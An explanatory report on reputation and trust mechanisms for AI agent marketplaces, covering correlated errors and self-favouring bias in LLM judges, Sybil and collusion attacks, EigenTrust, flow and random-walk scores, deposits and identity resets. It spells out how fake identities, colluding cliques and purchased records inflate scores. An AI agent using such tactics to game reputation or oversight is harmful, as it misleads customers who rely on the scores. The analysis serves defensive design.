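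Better models may make more correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, as did accurate models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

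None of these tests asked models to judge an agent's completed job from its records, so the correlation could be higher or lower for that task. Giving the judges more evidence, such as the invoices themselves, might reduce the correlation.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors can also favour particular agents. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers and found that a judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. It also marks down better models when they are right and it is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it.

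The evidence on whether judges favour models from their own family is more mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions without knowing who wrote them, and judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions closer to first than other judges did. That average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so it doesn't isolate favouritism towards other models in the family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two judges favoured their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a third disfavoured its own by 2.8 points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters on the same answers and found no family preference.

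The bias seems real in some settings, but its size on one task probably doesn't predict its size on another. Where it exists, an agent's reputation depends partly on which models its customers use as judges.

### What the remedies achieve

Under blind publication, neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted or a deadline has passed, which should prevent direct retaliation. When the freelance site RentACoder adopted it in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, according to Bolton and colleagues. But average ratings didn't change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre, a Brazilian site with blind ratings, 18.7 per cent of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or withdrawn, compared with 1.4 per cent on eBay's US site. Differences in payments or postal service between Brazil and the US could explain part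 of that gap.

Bolton and colleagues therefore ran a laboratory market with 192 students, who bid for goods as buyers and chose what quality to deliver as sellers. They compared eBay's open ratings with blind ratings and with a system that added a rating only buyers could give and sellers couldn't answer. Under open ratings, a seller with a score of 10 had about a 50 per cent chance of delivering high quality. Under either of the other systems the chance was about 80 per cent, so scores predicted quality better. The extra buyer rating raised the total gains from trade by 27 per cent. Blind ratings raised them by 16 per cent, which could have been chance, and reduced the share of buyers who left ratings from 80 to 68 per cent.

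eBay introduced the extra buyer rating in 2007. Among buyers who gave the lowest marks on it, about 15 per cent still left a positive public rating, which suggests that some had been hiding their complaints. One-sided rating suits agent markets where the customer takes most of the risk, and Cairn's ratings already work that way.

Neither change stops ratings from inflating. The freelance market that Filippas and colleagues studied already published ratings blind, and its standards fell anyway because employers were still reluctant to harm freelancers. Delay also conflicts with fast decay. If a service holds reports for two weeks and counts their age from the day of the job, reports with a three-day half-life will have almost no weight when they are published. Meanwhile, a dishonest agent could keep finding customers. Software can file a report within minutes, so a blind period of an hour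 might be enough.

When AI judges make correlated errors, mixing model families may help only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. At those correlations, ten judges from one family would be equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, and ten from different families would be equivalent to 2.5. Kohli found a smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of independent judges from 2.2 to 1.9.

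It seems better to choose judges by their measured errors than by who made them. Li and colleagues started with the most accurate models and replaced at most two with weaker ones that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25 to 56 per cent. Measuring errors requires tasks with known answers, which somebody has to prepare.

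People can supply those answers, and they seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. A service can't afford ten people for every invoice check, but it can have someone check a random sample. If an inspector re-examines 100 jobs that the AI judges approved and finds 12 bad ones, probably between 7 and 20 per cent of all the jobs they approved are bad. The inspector shouldn't be the customer, who may avoid reporting problems out of courtesy, as eBay buyers do.

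The sample sent to people must include jobs on which the judges agreed, even though this costs more than checking only disputed ones, because Kohli's nine models were still wrong 9 per cent of the time when they were unanimous. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors separately for each model it grades, which multiplies the number of inspections. AI judges can reduce that number, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of known answers required by more than half. A service that needs 200 human inspections to measure an agent's accuracy would still need at least 100 with such a judge's help.

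## Fake and colluding witnesses

Blind ratings, payments for honesty and spot checks all work best when each customer account belongs to a different customer. If one owner opened ten accounts, their reports show only what that owner wants others to believe. This is called a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to multiply its influence.

### Why counting reports fails

Suppose an agent has two good reports and twenty bad ones, all genuine, and Cairn's formula gives it a score of 0.17. Its owner then opens 200 accounts and files a perfect rating from each. The score rises to 0.90 and the confidence to 0.99, because the formula doesn't distinguish fake reports from genuine ones.

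Fast decay makes the attack easier because it limits the total weight an honest record can build up. If an agent gets one genuine report a day, about five fake reports can match the weight of its whole record under a three-day half-life, compared with about 130 under a ninety-day one.

John Douceur described the problem in 2002 and argued that a network can't solve it without a central authority to vouch for identities. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), the only exceptions require "unrealistic assumptions on resources and coordination". For example, a network could make every account solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, so that one computer couldn't answer for many accounts. But an attacker with a hundred times the usual computing power could still pass as about a hundred participants.

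A network can also try to limit each person to one identity, for instance by handing out identities at a physical gathering. This works poorly for AI agents, because one person may have good reasons to run fifty of them.

### Cairn's tests with liars

Chard and colleagues tested how many dishonest witnesses Cairn's scoring can tolerate. In their simulations, agents call one another and then rate the result. Honest agents always answer correctly and report truthfully. Slanderers always answer wrongly and rate everyone else 0. Colluders answer correctly only for members of their own clique, and they rate those members 1 and everyone else 0.

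Chard and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random runs. While slanderers were a minority, the scoring almost never condemned an honest agent, but as their share approached half, it condemned nearly all honest agents. Similarly, when the simulation assigned work at random, the scoring caught colluding cliques that were in the minority, but detection collapsed once they were no longer a minority.

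The failure is sudden because an honest agent's mean score is roughly the honest share of its witnesses, since it gets 1 from every honest witness and 0 from every slanderer. With 30 per cent slanderers the mean is about 0.7, and with 60 per cent it is about 0.4. A customer who rejects agents below 0.5 will therefore accept nearly all the honest agents in the first case and almost none in the second. When colluders are in the majority, the clique also scores above 0.5, so the customer accepts the bad agents and rejects the good ones.

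An honest majority may be a reasonable assumption inside a company, where an administrator issues the accounts. In an open network, the attacker chooses the share of lying witnesses. The simulation tests how Cairn performs at a given share, but not how hard it is for an attacker to reach that share. Cairn's access keys are a weak barrier if one owner can obtain many.

### EigenTrust: weighting reports by who files them

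A service can give more weight to reports from agents that are well regarded. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied this idea to file sharing, where malicious users were passing off fake files as real ones. They assumed users who supply good files will probably also be honest about the files they receive.

Suppose Alder, Birch and a third agent, Cedar, regularly hire one another.

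1. Each agent subtracts the bad jobs it has received from the good ones. Alder has had nine good jobs and one bad one from Birch, for a local score of 8, and three good and one bad from Cedar, for a score of 2. Birch gives each of the others 5. Cedar gives Alder 4 and Birch −2.
2. Each agent changes its negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that its scores add up to 1.

| Rater | Share for Alder | Share for Birch | Share for Cedar |
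|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Birch | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Cedar | 1.0 | 0 | – |

3. The calculation places all the trust with Alder, which the network's founders run, and lets each agent pass on what it holds according to its shares. After one round Birch has 0.8 and Cedar 0.2. In the next, Birch passes 0.4 to each of the others and Cedar passes its 0.2 to Alder, leaving Alder with 0.6, Birch with 0 and Cedar with 0.4. After many rounds the amounts settle at about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.
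4. To stop a group from trapping the trust, each round also returns a fixed fraction *a* to participants that the network trusts in advance:

new trust = (1 − *a*) × trust passed on + *a* × *p*

Here *p* is a participant's share of the advance trust. If Alder has all of it and *a* is 0.2, the final amounts are 0.49 for Alder, 0.31 for Birch and 0.20 for Cedar.

The division in step 2 prevents an agent from gaining influence by exaggerating. Cedar could give Alder a million points and still pass on the same amount of trust. But the division also removes information, since a zero may mean that an agent failed or that the rater has never met it. The final amounts are shares of a fixed total, so Birch's 0.31 isn't a success rate and would shrink if more agents joined.

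The pull in step 4 reduces the trust that colluding agents hold. Suppose Birch and Cedar have the same owner, praise only each other, and have never done a good job for Alder. An agent that has given no positive scores passes its trust to the pre-trusted participants, which here means Alder keeps its own. If each agent started with a third of the trust, Birch and Cedar would together hold two thirds forever without the pull. With it, they lose a fifth of their share every round and hold about 0.07 of the total after ten rounds.

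Birch and Cedar do much better if they first win Alder's endorsement. With Alder's scores as in the table, and Birch and Cedar again praising only each other, the pair ends up with 0.80 of the trust, compared with 0.51 if they had rated honestly. The pull doesn't protect against a group that a pre-trusted participant endorses.

In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads even when 70 per cent of the participants belonged to one malicious group. Cairn's scoring fails well before that point. But EigenTrust has an advantage, because Kamvar and colleagues assume that its pre-trusted participants are honest. They call these participants "essential" and suggest that a network might choose very few of them, such as its own designers.

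### Why a rule that treats everyone alike must fail

A cleverer formula can't remove the need for some such starting point. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule is Sybilproof, except a useless one that gives everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if the scores stay the same when the participants swap labels. The scores then depend only on the pattern of reports, not on whose they are. Simple counts and averages are symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without its pre-trusted participants.

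Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 fake agents to a network of 1,000 real ones and makes them rate one another exactly as the real ones do. The network now consists of two identical halves. A scoring rule that ignores names must give each fake agent the same score as the real agent it copies, so the attacker controls an agent that scores as high as the best real one.

An asymmetric rule can measure trust from a particular participant, called a seed. The copied network then earns no trust because no path of good reports leads from the seed into it. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores based on paths or flows are Sybilproof. Their results concern a network at one moment, so they don't rule out an attacker who behaves well for a year and then cheats. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later proposed requirements for resisting the most damaging attacks, in which the attacker's gains can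 grow without limit relative to the honest work behind them.

Even with a seed, the defence depends on the attacker fooling few real participants. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes two systems for detecting fake accounts on social networks, SybilGuard and SybilRank. Both assume that honest users are well connected to one another and have few links to the fakes. The paper also cites Schoenebeck and colleagues, who showed that such methods fail against attacks at the edge of the network, where honest users have few connections.

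### TrustChain's score

Iftode's draft for TrustChain measures trust as a flow from seeds through a network of pipes formed by signed records. Each block that one agent signs about another adds 0.5 to the capacity of the pipe between them. The software finds the maximum flow, which is the most that could run from the seeds to a given agent through all the pipes at once. Fake agents can build large pipes among themselves, but the total flow that reaches them is limited by the capacity of the pipes leading to them from honest agents.

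The score multiplies three numbers:

trust = connectivity × integrity × diversity

Integrity is the fraction of the agent's chain before the first broken link or invalid signature. Diversity is the number of distinct partners divided by five, up to a maximum of 1. Connectivity comes from two formulas in different parts of the draft:

F = maximum flow ÷ total capacity out of the seeds, up to a maximum of 1

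connectivity = F ÷ 3, up to a maximum of 1

Seeds always score 1, and an agent that no flow reaches scores 0.

In the example in the draft's appendix, Alice is a seed who has completed two jobs with Bob, and Bob has completed one with Carol. The pipe from Alice to Bob has a capacity of 1, and the pipe from Bob to Carol has a capacity of 0.5. All the chains are intact.

- Bob receives a flow of 1, so his connectivity is 1/3. He has two partners, so his diversity is 0.4 and his score is 0.333 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.133.
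- Carol receives a flow of 0.5, so her connectivity is 0.167. She has one partner, so her diversity is 0.2 and her score is 0.033.

Iftode attributes these low scores to the network's small size and expects them to rise as Bob and Carol work with more partners. But under the draft's formulas, F can't exceed 1, so connectivity can't exceed one third, and neither can the score of any agent that earns its trust through work. A customer who required a score of at least 0.5 would reject every agent except the seeds and agents to which a seed has delegated authority.

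This problem doesn't show in the example because Alice's total capacity happens to be 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob had completed twenty jobs instead of two. The maximum flow to Bob would be 10, but Alice's total capacity would also be 10, so F would still be 1 and Bob's score would still be 0.133. The appendix skips the division, and by its method Bob's connectivity would reach 1 and his score 0.4.

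The mismatch looks like an oversight. Iftode describes the 3 as the number of independent paths needed for full credit, but neither version counts paths. If the software used the undivided flow, six jobs for a single seed would earn full connectivity through one path. Until a new draft resolves the mismatch, two programs that follow different parts of the current one could give the same agent very different scores.

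Diversity is also easy to fake. If Carol invents four partners and signs one job with each, her diversity rises from 0.2 to 1 and her score from 0.033 to 0.167, which puts her ahead of Bob. The draft gives a score of zero to an attacker who has no link to a seed, but an attacker with one small genuine link can multiply its score by five by inventing partners.

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, point out another weakness of maximum flow. The software calculates each agent's flow separately, so the same pipe can support any number of fakes. If Carol connects a hundred fake agents directly to her own account with wide pipes, each can receive the same flow of 0.5 that she does. Maximum flow therefore limits each fake's score but not their total. This may not matter to a customer choosing one agent for one job, but it would matter to a service that gives out votes or rewards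 by score.

### Random walks and combined paths

Nasrulin and colleagues' method, MeritRank, replaces the flow with random walks, and Iftode's draft allows it as an alternative. In the draft's version, the software starts 10,000 walks from the seeds. At each step a walk either stops or moves along a pipe to a neighbouring agent, with each pipe's chance of being picked proportional to its capacity. An agent's score depends on how often the walks visit it.

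A hundred fakes side by side must now share the walks that reach their owner. An attacker can instead arrange them in a long chain or a loop to keep each walk among the fakes for longer, so walks stop at random. Under the draft's default, a walk continues with a probability of 0.85 at each step. Each arrival at the attacker's agent can therefore produce at most 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, further visits to fakes on average, however many fakes there are. In their main experiments, Nasrulin and colleagues use a probability of 0.6, which lowers the limit to 1.5.

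The stricter setting also hurts honest agents far from any seed. At most 13 per cent of walks can reach an agent four steps away, compared with 52 per cent under the draft's default. MeritRank can also reduce an agent's score when nearly all the walks to it pass through one intermediary. Groups of fakes often show this pattern, but an honest newcomer with a single customer shows it too.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these measures on 153 weeks of activity in the online forum of MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, with 2,057 participants. They gave the attacker the account of one of the ten most reputable members and let it add fakes every week. Early stopping and the penalty for a single intermediary both limited the attacker's gains, and random walks resisted the attack better than maximum flow.

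The attacker gained least without time decay and more as old feedback decayed faster, because the fakes it added each week benefited from the extra weight of recent feedback. Nasrulin and colleagues warn against applying time decay naively, though they don't reject it. A service that wants recent evidence to count for more could give a recent report extra weight only after checking that its author has a history of its own.

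Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, combine paths in another way. NostrAgent is a system in which agents sign statements about one another's abilities, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A customer's operator chooses some trusted starting points, called anchors, and the software looks for paths from them to the agent in question. It multiplies the confidences along each path and halves the result for every step. It then combines the paths as if each were an independent chance of being right:

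trust = 1 − (1 − value of path 1) × (1 − value of path 2) × …

Suppose two paths lead to Birch, and each has two steps with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. Each path is worth 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18. Together they give 1 − 0.82² = 0.33, and ten such paths would give 0.86.

The weak point is the assumption that paths are independent. Suppose an anchor mistakenly gives a fake agent a confidence of 0.9. If the fake endorses its owner's main agent directly, the path is worth 0.225. If it instead endorses ten other fakes, each of which endorses the main agent, there are ten paths worth 0.1125 each, and the combined trust is 0.70. The formula treats these paths as ten independent pieces of evidence, although they all depend on the anchor's one mistake.

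Larsen and Moghaddam found the same problem in their tests, where a ring of twenty fake agents reached a trust of 0.998. They rely on cost to deter attackers, and assume that each identity requires a payment of at least 1,000 satoshis (0.00001 bitcoin). Five fakes then reach a trust of 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis, or $3 with bitcoin at $60,000. They accept that this deters attackers but doesn't stop them. Their system allows only positive statements, so nobody can slander a competitor, but an honest customer can't warn others either.

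### Limiting the money at risk

A customer may not need to know which agents are fake if fakes can steal only a limited amount. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) measures trust in money. Each participant extends a certain amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if paths from the buyer to the seller have enough unused trust to cover it. The system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes. It then destroys the reserved trust if the result was bad, or frees it if the result was good and adds new trust from the buyer to the seller, equal to the payment.

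Suppose two honest participants each extend $10 to a fraudster's agents. Every payment from an honest buyer to the fraudster must use some of that $20, so honest buyers can never have more than $20 at risk with the fraudster at once. Creating another thousand agents doesn't raise that limit. In tests with up to 10,000 fakes, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under two simpler rules, one based on the number of good reports and the other on the volume of business, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes, because those rules let every new identity qualify for the full amount.

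The limit applies at any one moment and doesn't cap losses over time. A fraudster could do ten $10 jobs well, gain up to $100 of new trust, and then take $100 for work it never does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that good feedback can raise the limit. They add that if a buyer doesn't notice a failure before the deadline, the system may restore the trust. Birch's furniture importer, who learned of the missed duplicates after four months, would probably have noticed too late.

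The system also limits the damage from slander. A malicious buyer can pay for good work and then report it as bad, which destroys trust between the honest participants along the path. The trust destroyed can't exceed the buyer's payments to honest agents multiplied by one less than the maximum number of steps in a path. With paths of up to six steps, $1 of payments could destroy up to $5 of trust.

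These guarantees also block legitimate business. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum payments and tried 100 payments across it. Even with the loosest path-length limits they tested, only half went through, and 44 per cent were impossible because the network didn't contain enough trust. Nearly all the payments succeeded in denser artificial networks, so the success rate may improve as markets grow. Approving a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is cheap for Birch's $150 job but not for many agent payments. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 66 million of them from x402, a system for paying automatically for web services, and found a median of only $0.01.

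### Who chooses the seeds

All these defences start with someone whom the system trusts without evidence. This is a serious objection to the promise that agents must earn all trust. In EigenTrust, the trusted parties may be the network's designers. Johnson, who uses EigenTrust in a knowledge base for agents, suggests "administrator-endorsed agents". AgentValve begins with a set of "TrustRoots" that it assumes are honest. Whoever sets up the system decides how much trust flows from those roots and to whom.

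Removing the seeds doesn't help. Without them, Iftode's formula uses only the integrity of the agent's chain. An empty chain has perfect integrity, so a newly created name scores 1. Iftode therefore recommends this mode only for closed groups that have already checked their members' identities, and those checks again require an authority.

TrustChain even gives more weight to granted trust than to earned trust. A seed can delegate authority for up to thirty days to other agents, who split its score of 1 equally. In the draft's example, Alice delegates to Bob and Carol, who get 0.5 each. When she revokes Bob's delegation, Carol's score rises to 1. An agent with no delegation can't exceed 0.33, even after years of excellent work.

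Other parts of these systems also depend on an authority. A network that relies on Pelto's scanners needs someone to decide who may run one and whether a suspended scanner may return. A system that rewards accurate reports needs someone to decide which reports were accurate. In Johnson's knowledge base, an entry that attracts too many disputes goes to an administrator. Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that no reputation system can at once cover every kind of contribution, do without trusted parties and fully resist Sybil attacks.

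Defenders of earned reputation can reply that users may choose their own seeds, as operators do in NostrAgent when they pick their own anchors. A seed also has less power than a certificate issuer, because it doesn't have to approve each agent. An agent that the seed doesn't know can still earn trust through others.

In Anduin, the providers a buyer already pays serve as its seeds, so it doesn't have to draw up a list. Suppose a hotel regularly pays a translation agent, and the furniture importer pays both that agent and Birch. When the hotel looks for someone to check invoices, the importer's payments count as evidence for Birch. In the basic version, Birch's rating can't exceed the amount the hotel has paid its own providers. To pose as a customer like the importer, an attacker must spend real money at the translation agent, and a large fake payment to its own agent won't make up for a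 small payment there.

Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks on 813 buyers. Under the best-performing version of their method, an attacker had to spend about 20 per cent of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent under a rule that simply counts shared customers. That version also ranked the buyer's actual next new provider first for 23.6 per cent of buyers, while ranking by number of customers did so for 3.7 per cent. However, the average buyer in the full data had spent only about $37 in five months, and a fifth of that is about $7.50. The method also assumes that the attacker runs none of the buyer's current providers, and it treats a payment as a sign of satisfaction, which the importer's payment to Birch was not.

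With personal seeds, there is no longer one score for everyone. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) describes BarterCast, a reputation mechanism for peer-to-peer file sharing in which the same participant can have a high reputation with one user and a low one with another. Birch could no longer advertise a score of 0.90, because it would be correct only for certain customers. An auditor couldn't check the score without knowing whose seeds to use, and two companies couldn't write a minimum score into a contract without first agreeing on a list of seeds. Someone must also calculate scores separately for each user.

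Newcomers are at the greatest disadvantage. A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings from Anduin, and a provider with no link to a buyer's current providers has no rating for that buyer, however good its work is. New users would probably start with the seeds their software supplies, and many would never change them. The company that writes the default list of seeds would then have much of the influence of a certificate authority, although users could replace the list without leaving the network.

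## When an agent can abandon a bad name

The operator of an agent with a bad record can drop the agent's name and register a new one, which is called an identity reset. In Cairn, this would raise an agent's score from 0.17 to the starting score of 0.5. The starting score therefore limits how severely a service can punish an agent, because no operator has to keep a name that scores lower than a new one.

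The threat of a bad score deters misconduct only if starting again costs the operator more than the misconduct brings in. Suppose an agent earns $10 a week, and its operator values money received next week at 99 per cent of money received now. The agent's earnings from now on are worth

10 + 10 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.99² + … = 10 / (1 − 0.99) = $1,000

If a theft ended the agent's career, only a theft of more than $1,000 would be profitable. But suppose the agent can switch to a new name that earns nothing for eight weeks and then does as well as the old one. On the day of the switch, the new name is worth 0.99⁸ × $1,000, or $923. Switching costs the operator $77, so any theft above $77 is profitable. Newcomers would have to earn nothing for 69 weeks to make a $500 theft unprofitable.

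The calculation applies to the operator, who chooses the model and keeps the money. A bad score can't discourage failures that nobody chose, such as a mistake or a hidden instruction in the agent's input.

### Why a better reputation can be more tempting

In the example, the amount an agent could steal stays the same however good its record is. In practice, customers entrust more money to an agent with a better record, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* models this problem mathematically.

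In the model, an agent's record consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level *F* measures how favourable the reports are, and the maturity *M* measures how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine *v*, the amount of money that customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the paper's numerical work, *v* is the square root of *F* × *M*, so customers entrust no money to an agent whose *M* is 0, even if its *F* is 1.

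In each period, the operator either works honestly or steals once and starts again. Honest work earns a fee *f* on each dollar entrusted. The operator also chooses a quality of service *q*, which costs *c*(*q*) and improves later reports. Theft yields a share θ of the money entrusted, but the operator then pays a reset cost *K* and continues with the poor record of a new name. Honesty is the better choice exactly when

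*fv* + the highest value of [β*V*(next record) − *c*(*q*)] ≥ θ*v* − *K* + β*V*(new name)

Here β is the discount factor for one period, and *V* is what a record is worth to an operator who makes the most profitable choice in every later period. The paper calls the right side minus the left side the temptation to cheat.

A better record raises both sides, since it increases the future fees as well as the possible theft. The paper works out which grows faster when a single job barely changes the record. Future fees are then worth *fv*/(1 − β), so temptation rises with reputation if

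θ > *f* / (1 − β)

In the paper's main example, the operator can steal 70 per cent of the money and earns a fee of 6 per cent. The table applies the formula to an agent that could handle up to $1,000 per period. For that agent, the reset cost is $50 and a new name gets $10 of business.

| Money entrusted per period | Theft, β = 0.9 | Honesty, β = 0.9 | Theft, β = 0.95 | Honesty, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
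| $200 | $95 | $120 | $101 | $240 |
| $1,000 | $655 | $600 | $661 | $1,200 |

With β at 0.9, the operator stays honest while the agent is small and steals once customers entrust it with more than $446. With β at 0.95, the operator earns more by staying honest at both sizes, and a better reputation gives it more reason to do so.

The discount factor β depends on how often customers come. If an operator discounts at 0.99 a week, β is about 0.59 for an agent that works once a year, preparing annual accounts. With a 6 per cent fee, all its future fees are worth about 15 per cent of the money entrusted to it in a year. Ignoring the reset cost, the operator would gain by stealing any larger share.

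The paper also solves the full model numerically and finds that theft generally pays at a smaller share of possible records when the thief must take a new name than when it can keep the old one. A thief that keeps its name also keeps most of its maturity, and one theft barely lowers a simple average. After 100 good jobs, a single bad report lowers the Beta mean only from 0.990 to 0.981. A service that treats theft like any other bad job may therefore give the thief no reason to take a new name.

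The simple formula is accurate when each new report makes up about a thousandth of the record, but becomes less reliable as that share rises towards a fifth. At higher shares, more reputation can increase temptation at some reputation levels and reduce it at others. Cairn can reach the high end, because with one report a day and a three-day half-life, each new report makes up about a fifth of an agent's evidence.

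These results come from theory and simulation, with no data from agent markets. The model also assumes that a theft always damages the thief's record. If customers often miss thefts, or find out months later, stealing becomes more attractive than the formula implies.

### Adding a deposit

The paper's model also allows for a stake, a deposit that a thief forfeits. The stake is a fixed share of the money entrusted, so it grows with the amount that could be stolen. It costs even an honest operator something, because the operator could have used the money elsewhere.

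With β at 0.9 and a cost of 3 per cent of the deposit per period, the simplified model needs a deposit of about 8 per cent of the money entrusted to make honesty more profitable than cheating at every size. If the operator compared only this period's profits, the deposit would have to be about 61 per cent. In this example, reputation provides most of the incentive to be honest, and the deposit provides the rest.

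Increasing the deposit can raise the temptation to steal for agents that handle a lot of money if the deposit's cost per period is greater than 1 − β. In the simplified model, this never makes an honest agent steal as long as the deposit costs less than the fee brings in. If it costs more, honest work loses money. The paper also finds that honest operators invest less in quality as the required stake rises, and it suggests letting deposits earn interest while they are locked up.

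Somebody must also decide when an agent forfeits its stake. This is easy if the agent fails to return money by a deadline, but harder if it does a poor invoice check. The furniture importer took four months to discover the duplicates Birch had missed, so a stake would have protected the importer only if the money had stayed locked up that long.

Escrow can also leave an operator less to steal. ERC-8183, a draft standard for agent payments, holds the customer's money until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. This lowers θ for the fee, but it doesn't protect data or other money the agent handles during the job.

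### Who pays when names are free

If new names are free, customers can discourage agents from abandoning a bad name by treating newcomers badly. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that a market in their model largely can't avoid this treatment of newcomers.

In the model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators gain 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gains 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheaters get nothing. In every period a fixed fraction of players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name, but a player can take a new name at any time.

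When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous period. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with them. Players could instead agree to stop all cooperation after a single act of cheating. That would make cheating unprofitable, but one malicious player or mistaken keystroke would then end cooperation for everyone.

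In the arrangement that survives mistakes, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. If 5 per cent of players leave each period, established players must cheat newcomers about 54 per cent of the time to make starting again under a new name unprofitable. Each time, the newcomer gets 2 points less than under mutual cooperation and the established player gets 1 more, so together they lose 1 point. Players lose about half a point on average over a career worth about 20 points.

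Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than treating all newcomers badly. Customers can't single out returning cheats for bad treatment, because a returning cheat looks exactly like an honest newcomer.

This is one cause of the cold-start problem, the difficulty of getting work without a record when only work can produce one. Even a customer who expects most newcomers to be honest has to withhold some trust, since treating newcomers generously would give established agents a reason to cheat and return under a new name. Dues can take many forms. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send theirs first. A new AI agent might have to accept lower fees, payment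 after inspection or only harmless tasks.

Some dues imposed on newcomers waste more than others. Giving a newcomer only tiny jobs leaves a capable agent underused and benefits nobody. If the newcomer charges less instead, customers gain what it loses. In their model, Friedman and Resnick found such transfers more efficient than a slow start.

Dues harm agents with short careers most. In the model, if 20 per cent of players leave each period instead of 5 per cent, the loss rises from 2.6 to 11 per cent of what full cooperation would produce. Many AI agents could have short careers, since an operator may create one for a single project. If new names earn nothing for eight weeks, an honest agent built for a six-week project would never earn anything.

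An entry fee can replace the dues. It doesn't need a judge, and the money can go to existing participants. However, Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter wealthy players shuts out poor ones. For agents, a fee too high for a student with a useful program might be trivial for a fraud ring.

Friedman and Resnick's other solution is to let each person have only one trusted name in each market. An intermediary checks who is applying, then signs the new name without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature. Customers know that the holder can't get another such name, but neither they nor the intermediary knows who the holder is. Anyone may still use an ordinary name, which customers treat with suspicion. In the model, this scheme restores nearly full cooperation.

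Because one person may run many agents, the permanent name would have to belong to the operator. If one agent stole, all the operator's agents could then share the consequences. A permanent operator name would also greatly reduce the cold-start problem for a good operator's next agent, though not for a new operator. A credential issuer would have to verify that each operator applies only once.

### Buying somebody else's record

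An operator can also avoid the waiting period by buying a name with a good record. *Tempting the Agent* explains that ERC-8004 represents each agent as an ERC-721 token, digital property that its owner can transfer. In the example at the start of this section, an honest newcomer would pay up to $77 to skip the eight unpaid weeks.

Thieves may outbid honest buyers for established names. An operator that can steal $200 under each name could steal once every eight weeks by building the names itself, or every week by buying them. Ignoring discounting, it would make more by buying names than by building them at any price up to about $175 each.

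*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) studies a market of firms whose only asset is a name. When customers can't see names change hands, trade in names continues, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. If customers believed that only good firms bought them, a bad firm could buy one and charge a good firm's prices. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) uses a related model and finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better firms still can't distinguish themselves by the names they buy.

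A market for names could give an operator a reason to behave well during the last weeks before it retires an agent, when it otherwise has little. Friedman and Resnick cite a further model by Tadelis in which private sales keep owners honest until they leave. But Filipovich (2000) found that in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names didn't improve the outcome and sometimes made it worse.

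Tadelis's assumption that sales are hidden only partly fits agents. ERC-8004 publicly records the blockchain address that controls an agent, so customers can see when the agent's token moves to a new address. But an operator can hand over the private key, or sell the company that holds it, without moving the token. If a service cancelled an agent's score after every visible transfer, sellers would have a reason to use these hidden methods.

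Decay makes a purchased record less useful to its buyer, because the record soon needs new reports to support it. This protects customers from a buyer who hopes to win business on the old record for years, but does little against one who intends to steal within the week.

### Whether forgetting helps or hurts

Decay helps newcomers catch up because it limits how much evidence an old record can hold. An agent that gets one report a day reaches 90 per cent of that limit after ten days with a three-day half-life, and after about ten months with a ninety-day half-life. A shorter half-life shortens the cold start for honest newcomers, but it shortens it equally for thieves who start again under a new name.

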